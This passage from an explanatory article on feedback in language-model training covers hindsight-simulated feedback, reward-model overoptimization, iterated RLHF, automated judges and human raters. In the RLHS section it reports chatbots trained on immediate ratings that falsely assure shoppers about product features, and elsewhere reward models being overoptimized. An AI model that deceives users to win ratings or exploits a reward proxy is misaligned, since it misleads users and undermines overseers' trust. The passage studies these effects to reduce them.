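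*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes a similar system, GopherCite. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. On a set of factual questions, they approved 80% of the answers, and 90% when the system declined the third of the questions on which its confidence was lowest. A supported claim can still be false. The system answered one question with the claim that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and supported it with a quotation about the company's slogan. Similarly, a quotation from the packaging could support the claim that epoxy putty makes a permanent repair.

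Later systems also automated the checking. For *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model split long answers into single claims, search Google for each one, and decide whether the results supported it. Its verdicts matched those of crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then looked up 100 of the disputed claims themselves and sided with the automated checker on 76. The checker had an advantage, because it could search the whole web while the crowd workers used Wikipedia. The researchers' own conclusions also served as the correct answers for those 100 claims.

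Chatbots now routinely search the web and cite pages in their answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on such answers and found that people tended to prefer those with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. Like a confident tone, citations can therefore mislead raters who don't open the links.

A rater who opens the sources is still reading text. She might read a data sheet on a putty, for example, but someone else heated the putty to produce it. If the data sheet is too new to be in the training text, her rating can add a fact that the model lacks. A source already in the training text, such as an old forum post, can only make her judgement more accurate. Once the developer gives the model the same search engine, it can find the new data sheet itself.

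### Feedback after a simulated outcome

In *RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when judges learn the outcome before giving feedback. They start from the premise that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. This error is about the future, unlike that of the deceived raters in Lang and colleagues' mathematical work, who misjudged what a system had already done.

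Suppose a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to a customer, one without it is worth −1, and half of all televisions have it. A chatbot falsely assures the customer that a particular set has 8K, and she becomes 90% sure of it. She now expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and rates the chatbot accordingly. Once she has the television at home, its average value is 0 whatever the chatbot told her. The false assurance can raise the value she expects but not the average value she gets, so training on feedback given after she has the television should remove the incentive to lie.

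Liang and colleagues set up imaginary shops, each offering three versions of a product such as a television or a dishwasher. The chatbot could see a list of prices and features, but the customer had to ask about the features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. Anyone who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

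The researchers trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome of each purchase and gave the feedback. When it gave feedback immediately after the conversation, average satisfaction with one of the chatbots reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average value of the customers' decisions fell to −0.71. When it gave feedback after the simulated outcome, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the average value was 0.18.

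People took part only in testing the finished chatbots. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants through Prolific, and half used each version. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. All participants rated the chatbot a second time, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

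| Result with human participants | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision, at most 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Participants could judge the chatbots well only after they learned what they had bought. This is much better evidence for delaying the rating than the simulated results alone, although the task took about five minutes and nobody spent any money or received a television.

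The training feedback is harder to assess because it all came from Llama. In a separate check, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model's preference in all ten. That is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, a model that matched the majority 75% of the time would still agree on all ten about once in eighteen attempts.

The feedback could not have taught the chatbots any facts about real televisions, because a program had put the products together at random from lists of features. The chatbots seem to have learned to report a product's listed features accurately. This habit may also have carried over to other subjects. On one general question-answering test, a chatbot scored 0.41 before this training, 0.52 after training with simulated outcomes and 0.38 after training on immediate feedback. All the extra training was about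 shopping, so the improvement probably came from better use of what the model had already learned.

Plumbing advice would have no such product list, so the language model would have to simulate the outcome from what it had read. If it had learned from misleading packaging that putty is permanent, the imaginary homeowner would have a dry floor and approve of Answer A. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation matter less than errors in a rater's predictions, because the chatbot cannot influence them by what it says. Their results support this up to a point: when they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, less accurate model, the average value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But simulation protects only against persuasion. A simulator that always makes the same mistake about putty will reward the same bad advice every time, and the loop would settle on what the simulator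 has learned, including its mistakes.

Even an accurate outcome doesn't show whether another option would have been better. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes mentioned only a suitable one for $950, although its list also included a suitable one for $770. The customer bought the $950 machine, which did have adjustable racks, so the outcome would not have shown her that she had overpaid. Liang and colleagues addressed this problem by also training some chatbots with feedback that took all three products into account, but real buyers rarely learn what the other options would have been like.

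It also matters how long the judge waits. Liang and colleagues prove that if the judge sees N steps of what follows, the error in comparing two systems is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight that each step has relative to the one before. Suppose the steps are days, γ is 0.9 and a day can be worth anything from 0 to 1, so that the most anyone can get in total is 10. A judge who stops watching after ten days could still be wrong by as much as 3.1, but after fifty days the limit is about 0.05. If the putty fails in the fourth week, a homeowner who gives feedback the next morning will report a successful repair.

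### Judges who have worked on the question themselves

Some judges know about outcomes because they have already attempted the same task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data had changed.

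The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. They did nearly all the engineering without help, but the original authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers criticised the choice of data, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and writing that was very hard to follow.

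These judges had the results of their own unpublished experiments, which no model could have read. It's difficult to tell how much their verdicts depended on those results, because the automated reviewers to which the agents submitted their drafts raised many of the same objections. One of these reviewers was a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In the project on tables, for example, the agent tried a few ways of detecting a change, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such method could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a huge leap. The automated reviewer also pointed out that six failed statistics did not establish the conclusion.

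The automated reviewers and the human experts differed mainly in how much weight they gave each fault. The automated reviewers mixed the most serious faults with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer usually recommended a weak rejection where the human experts rejected the papers outright, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. People may learn which faults are fatal by working on a question for months, but Kirgis and colleagues did not compare the original authors with equally qualified people who had only read about the subject.

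The study also covers only two questions, though a second run on one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own methods, and were coauthors of the study. Both papers were bad, so the study could not test whether the automated reviewers would have recognised a good one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and also that there is no objective ground truth for research quality.

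Ordinary expert review would not have supplied that ground truth either. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A judge who has spent months on the exact question seems clearly better than an ordinary reviewer, though two such judges are too few to show how much better.

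### Tests that depend on an event

Verifiable rewards avoid disagreements between judges by relying on an event, such as a program passing its tests. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI agents have beaten human experts at several tasks with a fixed score to improve, such as making a small language model learn more efficiently. In their own study, the agents had no comparable score for the quality of a research question.

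Silver and Sutton's main example of a success is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then produced a hundred million more while working with a program that checks proofs, so no mathematician had to approve each one. The checker's verdict is a real event, since the program either accepts a proof or doesn't. But a theorem already follows from its axioms, as eigenvalues do from a matrix, so the verdict helps a real model without adding any information that the axioms lack.

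Other events depend on facts that no amount of reasoning from text would supply, such as how quickly a program runs on a particular machine. Even these events provide information only about the environment in which the test takes place. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Carta, Romac and colleagues trained a language model to follow instructions in a simulated world of rooms and objects. The model read a description of what was in front of it and chose one of six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. The simulator rewarded it for reaching the goal, so the researchers did not need a reward model based on people's preferences. They call the result functional grounding, and stress that it is relative to a particular environment, whose physics may differ from the real world's. If a programmer had made putty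 permanent in the simulator, the model would learn to rely on that permanence.

A check can also use real measurements and miss what matters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, points out that the positions of objects are enough to calculate the distance between them but not to decide whether something is clean. A moisture sensor under a repaired joint would detect a leak, but not putty that had got inside the pipe and was blocking the flow.

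People decide what an automated check measures, and they can get it wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and a computer runs tests to see whether it works. The set is called "Verified" because OpenAI hired 93 software developers in 2024 to screen the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The audit targeted the problems most likely to be faulty, so the rate is probably lower among the other 362. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a model could pass by remembering a solution.

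Those tests all ran, and the computer recorded the results correctly. But a developer who used the faulty tests as a reward would have trained a model to avoid some correct solutions.

Epoch had similar trouble with its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which Epoch published in June 2026, reports corrections for errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest group went from 50 problems to 43. Professional mathematicians had written these problems and their colleagues had reviewed them. Before the corrections, a model could solve a problem correctly and be marked wrong, and the checking program could not detect the error.

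Both organisations found the errors by examining the checks themselves more closely. This is still human judgement, but applied to the checks instead of to individual answers. A rater's mistake usually affects one comparison, while a mistake in an answer key affects every answer that any model gives to that question. An hour of an expert's time may therefore be more useful for correcting the key than for rating individual answers.

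### Which judgements add information about the world

The earlier test was whether a judgement adds information that the training text lacks. A web search passes only if it finds a new source. An outcome that a language model simulates from its training text fails, although it can make another model more honest about the information it has.

Reports from people who have tried a model's advice add information from outside the text, as long as nobody could have predicted their experience from the text. Graders who use their own unpublished results can add outside information too, but only if those results affect the grade. If a grader rejects a paper because it is badly written, the rejection conveys nothing about her experiments. Measurements of real equipment add information about whatever they measure, while a proof checker's verdicts add no outside information, however useful they are in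 training.

How much of the graders' knowledge can reach a model depends on what the developer records. A grade from 1 to 6 can carry at most log2(6), or about 2.6 bits, even if the grader spent months on the experiments behind it. Kirgis and colleagues also published the written reviews, which explain what was wrong and why. A developer who trained a model on the reviews as well as the grades could give it much more of what the graders knew, in the form of text.

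## Training studies that compare slow human judging with fast automated judging

The lawyers in the study of legal work described earlier typically took about two minutes to make a comparison and five to give a rubric score. Yang and colleagues recorded about 242 hours for some 3,000 judgements and valued that time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement. At two minutes a comparison, one person working full time could make about 1,200 in a week, which an automated judge would finish in an hour if it needed three seconds for each.

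Slow judging can affect training in three ways. Developers get fewer labels each week. The labels describe an older version of the model, because training continues while people judge its answers. The model also goes through more training between corrections, so any mistake in the reward model can do more damage.

These effects need different remedies. A company that hires ten times as many raters gets ten times as many labels, but if it still updates the reward model once a month, each mistake lasts just as long. If it pauses training while the raters work, their labels describe the current model, but the project takes longer.

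### Training too long against one reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a model trains too hard against a fixed reward model. Because enough human labels would have been very expensive, a large reward model replaced the raters, and its scores counted as the true reward. Gao and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized language models against these smaller models.

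At first, the true reward rose along with the small reward model's score. Later it fell, although the score kept rising. To describe this, Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3. The true reward reaches 2.6 at a distance of 5 and peaks at about 3.1 near a distance of 10. It then drops to 2.0 at a distance of 20 and returns to zero at about 28, where all the improvement has gone. The peak always comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), about 37% of the way to the point where nothing is left.

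They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, without any further training. Here the formula was

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons.

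Picking the answers with the highest scores also picks those that the reward model happens to overrate, because part of any high score is luck. This makes the true reward rise more slowly than the score, but does not usually make it fall. The fall probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

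More labels help with both problems. The reward models did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more comparisons above that. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. At two minutes each, 2,000 comparisons would take a person about 67 hours, so the number of labels need not be a serious obstacle at this scale. However, the reward models were small, and their labels came from a program that always gave the same verdict on the same pair.

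The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did not solve the problem. It made training stop improving sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

The "true reward" in these formulas is only what the simulated rater prefers. Gao and colleagues note that they did not measure another source of error, the difference between what raters choose and what they actually want. If the simulated rater gave high scores to answers that called putty a permanent repair, a model that recommended putty would get a high true reward. The formulas therefore describe how training departs from the simulated rater's preferences, and they would look the same if those preferences were wrong.

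### What a new reward model repairs

Developers can limit the damage by collecting new labels and training a new reward model before the old one has done much harm. Gao and colleagues worked out how much this should help. Suppose the language model travels the same total distance d, but in k equal stages with a new reward model for each. Each stage covers a distance of d/k, so the total is

R = k × (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

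The new reward models therefore add βd × ln k. With the same constants as before and a distance of 20, one reward model gives a true reward of 2.0, two give 6.2 and four give 10.3. Each doubling adds about the same amount, so going from weekly to daily updates would help less per update than going from monthly to weekly. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left both assumptions for others to test.

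Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 questions, a simulated rater chose between pairs of its answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new language model. The language model had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Most of the reward models were smaller, and the simulated rater had seven billion.

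In the first round, the true score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, because the reward models had become better at judging the kind of answers training produced. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method.

Keeping all the old comparisons and adding the new ones worked best, but this also gave the reward model more data each time. Results still improved greatly when each reward model learned only from the newest 1,000 questions, which is evidence that fresh labels help even when their number stays the same.

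Results also depended on where each round of training started. The safest choice was to return to the original language model every time and train it against the newest reward model. When the researchers instead continued from the latest language model, it overoptimized again in the second round. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was by then learning from newer comparisons. A late correction may therefore fail to undo overoptimization that happened while developers waited for it. Keeping an earlier copy of the model greatly reduces this problem, but developers then have to repeat some of the training.

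All of these improvements bring the reward model closer to the simulated rater. If that rater had been wrong about putty, four rounds would have trained the reward model to reproduce the mistake more accurately. New labels can correct the reward model's errors in predicting the rater's judgments, but correcting the rater's own errors requires someone to check what happened to the pipe.

### Weekly updates with people

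*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at Anthropic to update models repeatedly using new human judgments. Over about five weeks, the researchers updated their models roughly once a week, and crowd workers talked with the new versions and chose between their replies. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 that workers had made with earlier systems.

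Crowd workers preferred the models trained with the new comparisons, but those models had also learned from more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two models with identical settings. One learned from 44,000 comparisons of replies from the earliest system. The other learned from the same number, split equally among the earliest system, a system that used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, and the models from the weekly updates. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second model.

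So the benefit did not come only from having more labels. It may not have come only from having newer ones either, because the newer replies were also better and the mixture was more varied. Bai and colleagues also note that their crowd workers probably improved during the project, in which case some of the newer labels were more careful.

The new comparisons were also harder to predict. A reward model trained on all the data predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the earliest system, 70% for replies picked from several candidates, and 67% for replies from the weekly updates. Two good replies are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, so as a model improves, raters may need more time for each comparison while the developers want their labels sooner.

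Weekly updates also did not make the raters check facts. Bai and colleagues had told the raters that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The raters often preferred replies with broken web links. If they did so every week, each new reward model would again learn to score replies with links higher.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Meta's Llama 2 team also typically updated its models every week, and kept 1.5 million older comparisons from public sources in the mixture throughout. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the repeated process effective but expensive and time-consuming.

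### Answers from an older model

In the usual form of RLHF, the model keeps writing new answers during training and the reward model scores them immediately, so only the reward model is out of date. In some other methods, the answers are out of date because an earlier version of the model wrote them.

To save time, developers often train a model on answers written by an earlier version of it. Some answers take much longer to write than others, and a system that waits for the slowest one leaves expensive computers idle. Lambert explains that one group of computers can instead keep writing answers while another updates the model. Keeping training stable is difficult when the two groups are using different versions.

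The effect of the delay depends on its length. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. Before training, the model solved 47.4% of the problems in one test. It solved 53.7% when all the training answers came from the original model, and 58.9% when the researchers refreshed the answers every 100 training steps, about the same as with refreshing at every step.

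The results were similar for ordinary chatbot requests, where a reward model supplied the scores. An automated judge preferred the original model's answers to a set of reference answers 27.3% of the time. This rose to 53.2% after training on old answers only, 81.6% when the answers were refreshed every ten steps, and 83.1% when they were refreshed at every step. Never refreshing the answers gave much worse results, but refreshing them every ten steps instead of every step made little difference.

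Delay can do more damage when each training update is large. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied GRPO, a popular training method that compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more probable. They found that the highest learning rate (which controls how much each update changes the model) that avoided a sudden collapse in reward was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes of the answers. If a certain learning rate is safe when the answers are refreshed every 8 updates, only about a quarter of that rate is safe when they are refreshed every 32.

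A lower learning rate does not always prevent a collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A developer who stopped such a run early would see only rising rewards and might conclude that the delay was harmless.

Researchers have found several ways to make training on older answers more stable. *GAC* (2026) tested methods that trained on answers up to 16 updates old. On a model with eight billion parameters, the two strongest existing methods scored four or five percentage points below training on fresh answers. The paper's own method scored 53.7%, against 53.8% for fresh answers. Ordinary GRPO collapsed at a delay of 32 updates.

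Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the instability to a few old answers coming to dominate the updates. Their method makes smaller updates when this happens, and it kept training stable with answers up to 128 steps old. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports accuracy between 46.3% and 46.6% whether the refresh came every 8 updates or every 128. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for older answers matches or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and programming.

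This suggests that old answers are largely an engineering problem, at least on tasks where a program can check the result. A wrong solution to an equation is still wrong a month later, and a rater's verdict on the putty still holds unless the manufacturer has changed the product. Old labels usually stay correct, but the current model may no longer write answers like the ones they describe. Adjusting the learning rate cannot supply a verdict on a kind of mistake that no rater has seen.

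### Automated judges in place of raters

Training on an automated judge's comparisons, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), removes the delay of human judging. The best-known comparison with human feedback is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on automated feedback to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each about half the time.

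This is good evidence that automated labels can replace human ones for summaries. But a judge of summaries has the whole article to work from, so it needs no experience of the events described. A judge of the two putty answers has no such document, so we can infer little from success on summaries about whether it would choose correctly.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a team at Meta and New York University had a Llama 2 model write several answers to each question, score them itself, and train on the best and worst. Over three rounds, the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of a stronger model rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and automated judges often favour longer answers. Since every score came from a language model, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement was in accuracy.

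A model that judges its own answers can improve by making better use of what it has already learned, as when one of a network's 50 attempts at an eigenvalue is correct. But it has no new source of facts about pipes, and its judgements change as it trains. If training makes it favour putty more strongly, both its answers and its judgements will shift that way.

Gains from repeated judging also levelled off in later experiments with an outside judge. Wolf and colleagues saw little improvement after three rounds because the reward model by then nearly matched its simulated rater. Yi and colleagues retrained a digit generator 40 times, and it improved quickly, then stopped improving as it approached the verifier's knowledge centre. Faster judging would bring either plateau sooner but would not raise it.

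Developers can also combine different kinds of judgement. Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model on both mathematics problems with checked answers and ordinary requests scored by a reward model. On average it did better than models trained on only one of these, and it answered ordinary requests better than the model trained with the reward model alone. The answer checker can't assess a reply to an ordinary request, such as a question about plumbing, so that improvement must have come from something the model learned on mathematics.

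RLHF already combines slow human comparisons with a fast reward model, so the practical question is often how frequently people should correct the reward model.

### An illustration with two judges

The recursion used earlier can show how speed and accuracy interact:

x' = c + 0.7 × (x − c)

As before, x is the model's estimate, the truth is 0, and the model starts at −2. Suppose a human judge has a knowledge centre of 0.2 and completes one round a week, while an automated judge has a less accurate centre of 1 but completes seven. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured them for real judges.

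| Time | Error with the human judge | Error with the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 week | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| 2 weeks | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 weeks | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 7 weeks | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 10 weeks | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The automated judge gives a smaller error after one week, but the human judge gives a smaller one from the end of the second week onward. The error with the human judge is smallest in the seventh week and then grows towards 0.2, because the human is slightly wrong too.

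The automated judge would have given the best result if the developer had stopped it after three rounds, in the middle of the first week, when the error was 0.03. As before, the developer could have known when to stop only by checking against the truth.

Suppose the developer combines the judges by running six automated rounds each week and then one human round. The error settles at about 0.97 just before the human round and 0.74 just after it. Each human round reduces the error, but the next six automated rounds undo nearly all of the reduction.

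Having people correct the automated judge works much better. Suppose their weekly work moves the judge's centre three tenths of the way from its current position towards 0.2, and the judge still completes seven rounds a week. The error is then about 0.23 after ten weeks and falls towards 0.2, because the model closely follows the judge and the judge follows the people. New reward models do something similar in repeated RLHF.

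The recursion leaves out much, including noise, raters who learn, and the chance that training will find answers no judge has seen. Different numbers could also favour the automated judge. If its centre were 0.1, for example, it would be faster and more accurate than the human.

### Separating speed from the quality of the judge

None of these experiments separates the effect of judging speed from the effect of judge quality. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* replaced people with a much faster judge that also makes different mistakes. Bai and colleagues kept the number of labels constant, but their newer labels rated better answers and may have come from better raters.

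Lanchantin and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on delay. They kept the source of rewards the same and changed only how often the model supplied new answers. Their checker and reward model were always fast, so the experiment did not test delayed verdicts. Wolf and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of repeated correction, but they used a simulated rater that could label answers immediately.

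A direct test could use the same set of human comparisons in two training runs, adding the labels after a day in one and after a month in the other. A second pair of runs could delay an automated judge's verdicts in the same way. The researchers would need to check the final models against known answers, because the same judges' preferences would favour whichever model had learned their mistakes.

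### Using a few human labels to correct a fast judge

In evaluation, a developer can get some of the benefits of both kinds of judge without retraining anything. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to correct an automated judge's average score. A common version of the formula is

estimate = λ × (average judge score on all N answers) + average of (human score − λ × judge score) on n answers

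People score only the n answers the developer picked at random. The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. At λ = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average of the human scores.

Suppose an automated judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers about plumbing, and people check 200 of them. On those 200, the judge approves 78% and the people approve 64%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.80 + (0.64 − 0.78) = 0.66. The judge's approval rate was 14 percentage points too high on the checked answers, so the formula subtracts 14 points from its overall rate. The estimate is slightly higher than the human rate of 64% because the judge approved 80% of all the answers but only 78% of the checked ones, which suggests that the checked answers were a little worse than the rest.

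The uncertainty in the estimate has a variance of about

λ² × variance(judge score) / N + variance(human score − λ × judge score) / n

Once the judge has scored very many answers, the first part almost disappears. The rest depends on how well the judge's verdicts match the human ones answer by answer. A judge with exactly the right average would be no help if it approved the wrong answers.

This also explains the limit mentioned earlier. Dorner and colleagues proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the gold labels. Suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge is also right 80% of the time. In the most helpful case, the judge rejects every wrong answer but also a quarter of the right ones. With λ = 1, the judge saves no labels. With the best weight, λ = 0.5, the variance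 falls from 0.16 to 0.10, so 625 human labels with the judge give the same precision as 1,000 without it. If both were right 99% of the time, about 505 would be enough. As their accuracy approaches 100%, the number approaches 500 but never goes below it.

Slow judges still have an advantage when only a few hundred labels are needed, because they can spend longer on each one. At two minutes each, 200 checks take less than seven hours. At an hour each, they would take 200 hours, which is less time than the lawyers spent on their 3,000 judgements. An hour would be long enough to look up a data sheet or telephone somebody who had tried the repair. The formula corrects the automated judge towards whatever the people believe, so if they judged only how confident each answer sounded, the corrected figure would measure that too.

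## Evidence from rating work and deployed systems

Most of the raters described so far took part in studies with published instructions and time limits. Commercial rating is harder to examine. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, write that all the major technology companies obscure how they collect human feedback, arguably in part to avoid scrutiny of working conditions. Outsiders therefore learn about it mostly by imitating the work, comparing models before and after training, and reading what companies admit when something goes wrong. Some public websites also release the votes they collect.

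### Rating as a job

Companies often recruit raters in the Global South, and according to Juzek and Ward these workers tend to be young and are frequently underpaid and stressed. To imitate this work, the researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, nine in ten of them in Africa, and paid them about $15 an hour. Each participant chose between pairs of short biomedical abstracts. Most must have known little about the subjects, and the researchers told them that some items were hard and asked them to do their best.

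Two of the 25 pairs were attention checks, with a note halfway through the text that this was not a real item and an instruction to click the left button. The researchers excluded 158 people for failing these checks, 11 for finishing too few pairs and 18 for going too fast, together 46.8% of the participants. They assumed a minimum reading time of 225 milliseconds plus 25 for each character, or about 38 seconds for a pair with 1,500 characters, and rejected only ratings that took less than 40% of that time. They report that other online studies have had to exclude similar numbers.

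Raters who click at random weaken the signal if the developer doesn't notice them. Suppose attentive raters prefer the better answer 75% of the time, and a third of the workforce clicks at random. The recorded preference falls to 67%, and the gap a reward model learns between the two answers' scores falls from 1.10 to 0.69, though the better answer still scores higher. Raters who skim and judge by length or tone do more damage, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

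### When raters ask a chatbot

A rater who is short of time or lacks the knowledge to judge can paste the question and both answers into a chatbot. Using keystroke data and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model. Their figure does not measure how many raters do the same. Chatbot use is much harder to detect in rating than in writing, because a click leaves no text for a classifier to examine.

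In the earlier example of a hundred raters, ten had patched a joint like the one in the question and chose the correct answer, B, but the wrong answer, A, still won by 72 to 28. Suppose four of those ten ask a chatbot and submit its choice, A, instead of relying on their own experience. The ratings no longer reflect what those four learned from the work, but the developer still records a hundred human ratings. The vote becomes 76 to 24, and A's lead in the reward model grows from 0.94 to 1.15.

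A chatbot can also improve the ratings. If it was trained on the putty's data sheet, and 20 of the raters who judged by tone consult it and switch to B, the vote narrows to 52 to 48. But if the model in training has been trained on the same data sheet, these 20 ratings give it no new facts. The developer has paid people to pass on a chatbot's judgment, and these ratings keep the training inside the text loop, though nobody chose this. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also agree with each other more often.

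### Words that raters prefer

Raters can also affect a model's style. Juzek and Ward tested whether human feedback is why language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They compared two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, one from after pre-training (Base) and one from after further training that included people's preferences (Instruct). Both versions continued the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. Base used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and Instruct used it 51.4 times. For "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of these more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

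This places the change somewhere after pre-training, but it doesn't show that human feedback caused it, because Instruct was also trained to follow instructions and for safety. Juzek and Ward reply that nobody has linked those other steps to the overuse of words. Some of the largest increases are also based on very few occurrences, since 0.6 per million means the word appeared only once or twice in everything Base wrote. "Radar" apparently made the list because a few abstracts were about radar.

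The study used its 400 participants to gather more direct evidence. Llama Instruct wrote hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. The researchers chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many of the words that Instruct favours and the other contained few. They left out versions with notorious words such as "delve", which people might recognise. Participants preferred the version with more of Instruct's favoured words in 52.4% of 4,039 usable ratings.

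Training can enlarge a preference this small. With odds of 1.10 to 1 and a penalty β of 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the favoured version by 1.10 to the tenth power, or about 2.6. That is still far below the increase of more than eightyfold for "nuanced". People chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", perhaps because they had begun to notice the word.

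So raters' taste may explain part of the overuse, but the versions in the experiment could have differed in sentence structure as well as vocabulary, and nobody trained a model on the ratings to see whether it picked up the words. The evidence for claims about other habits is even weaker. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls human feedback probably the decisive cause of models' frequent use of emphatic corrections of the form "not X but Y", but acknowledges that this is an inference, because its measurements compare fine-tuned models with human writers and include no base model.

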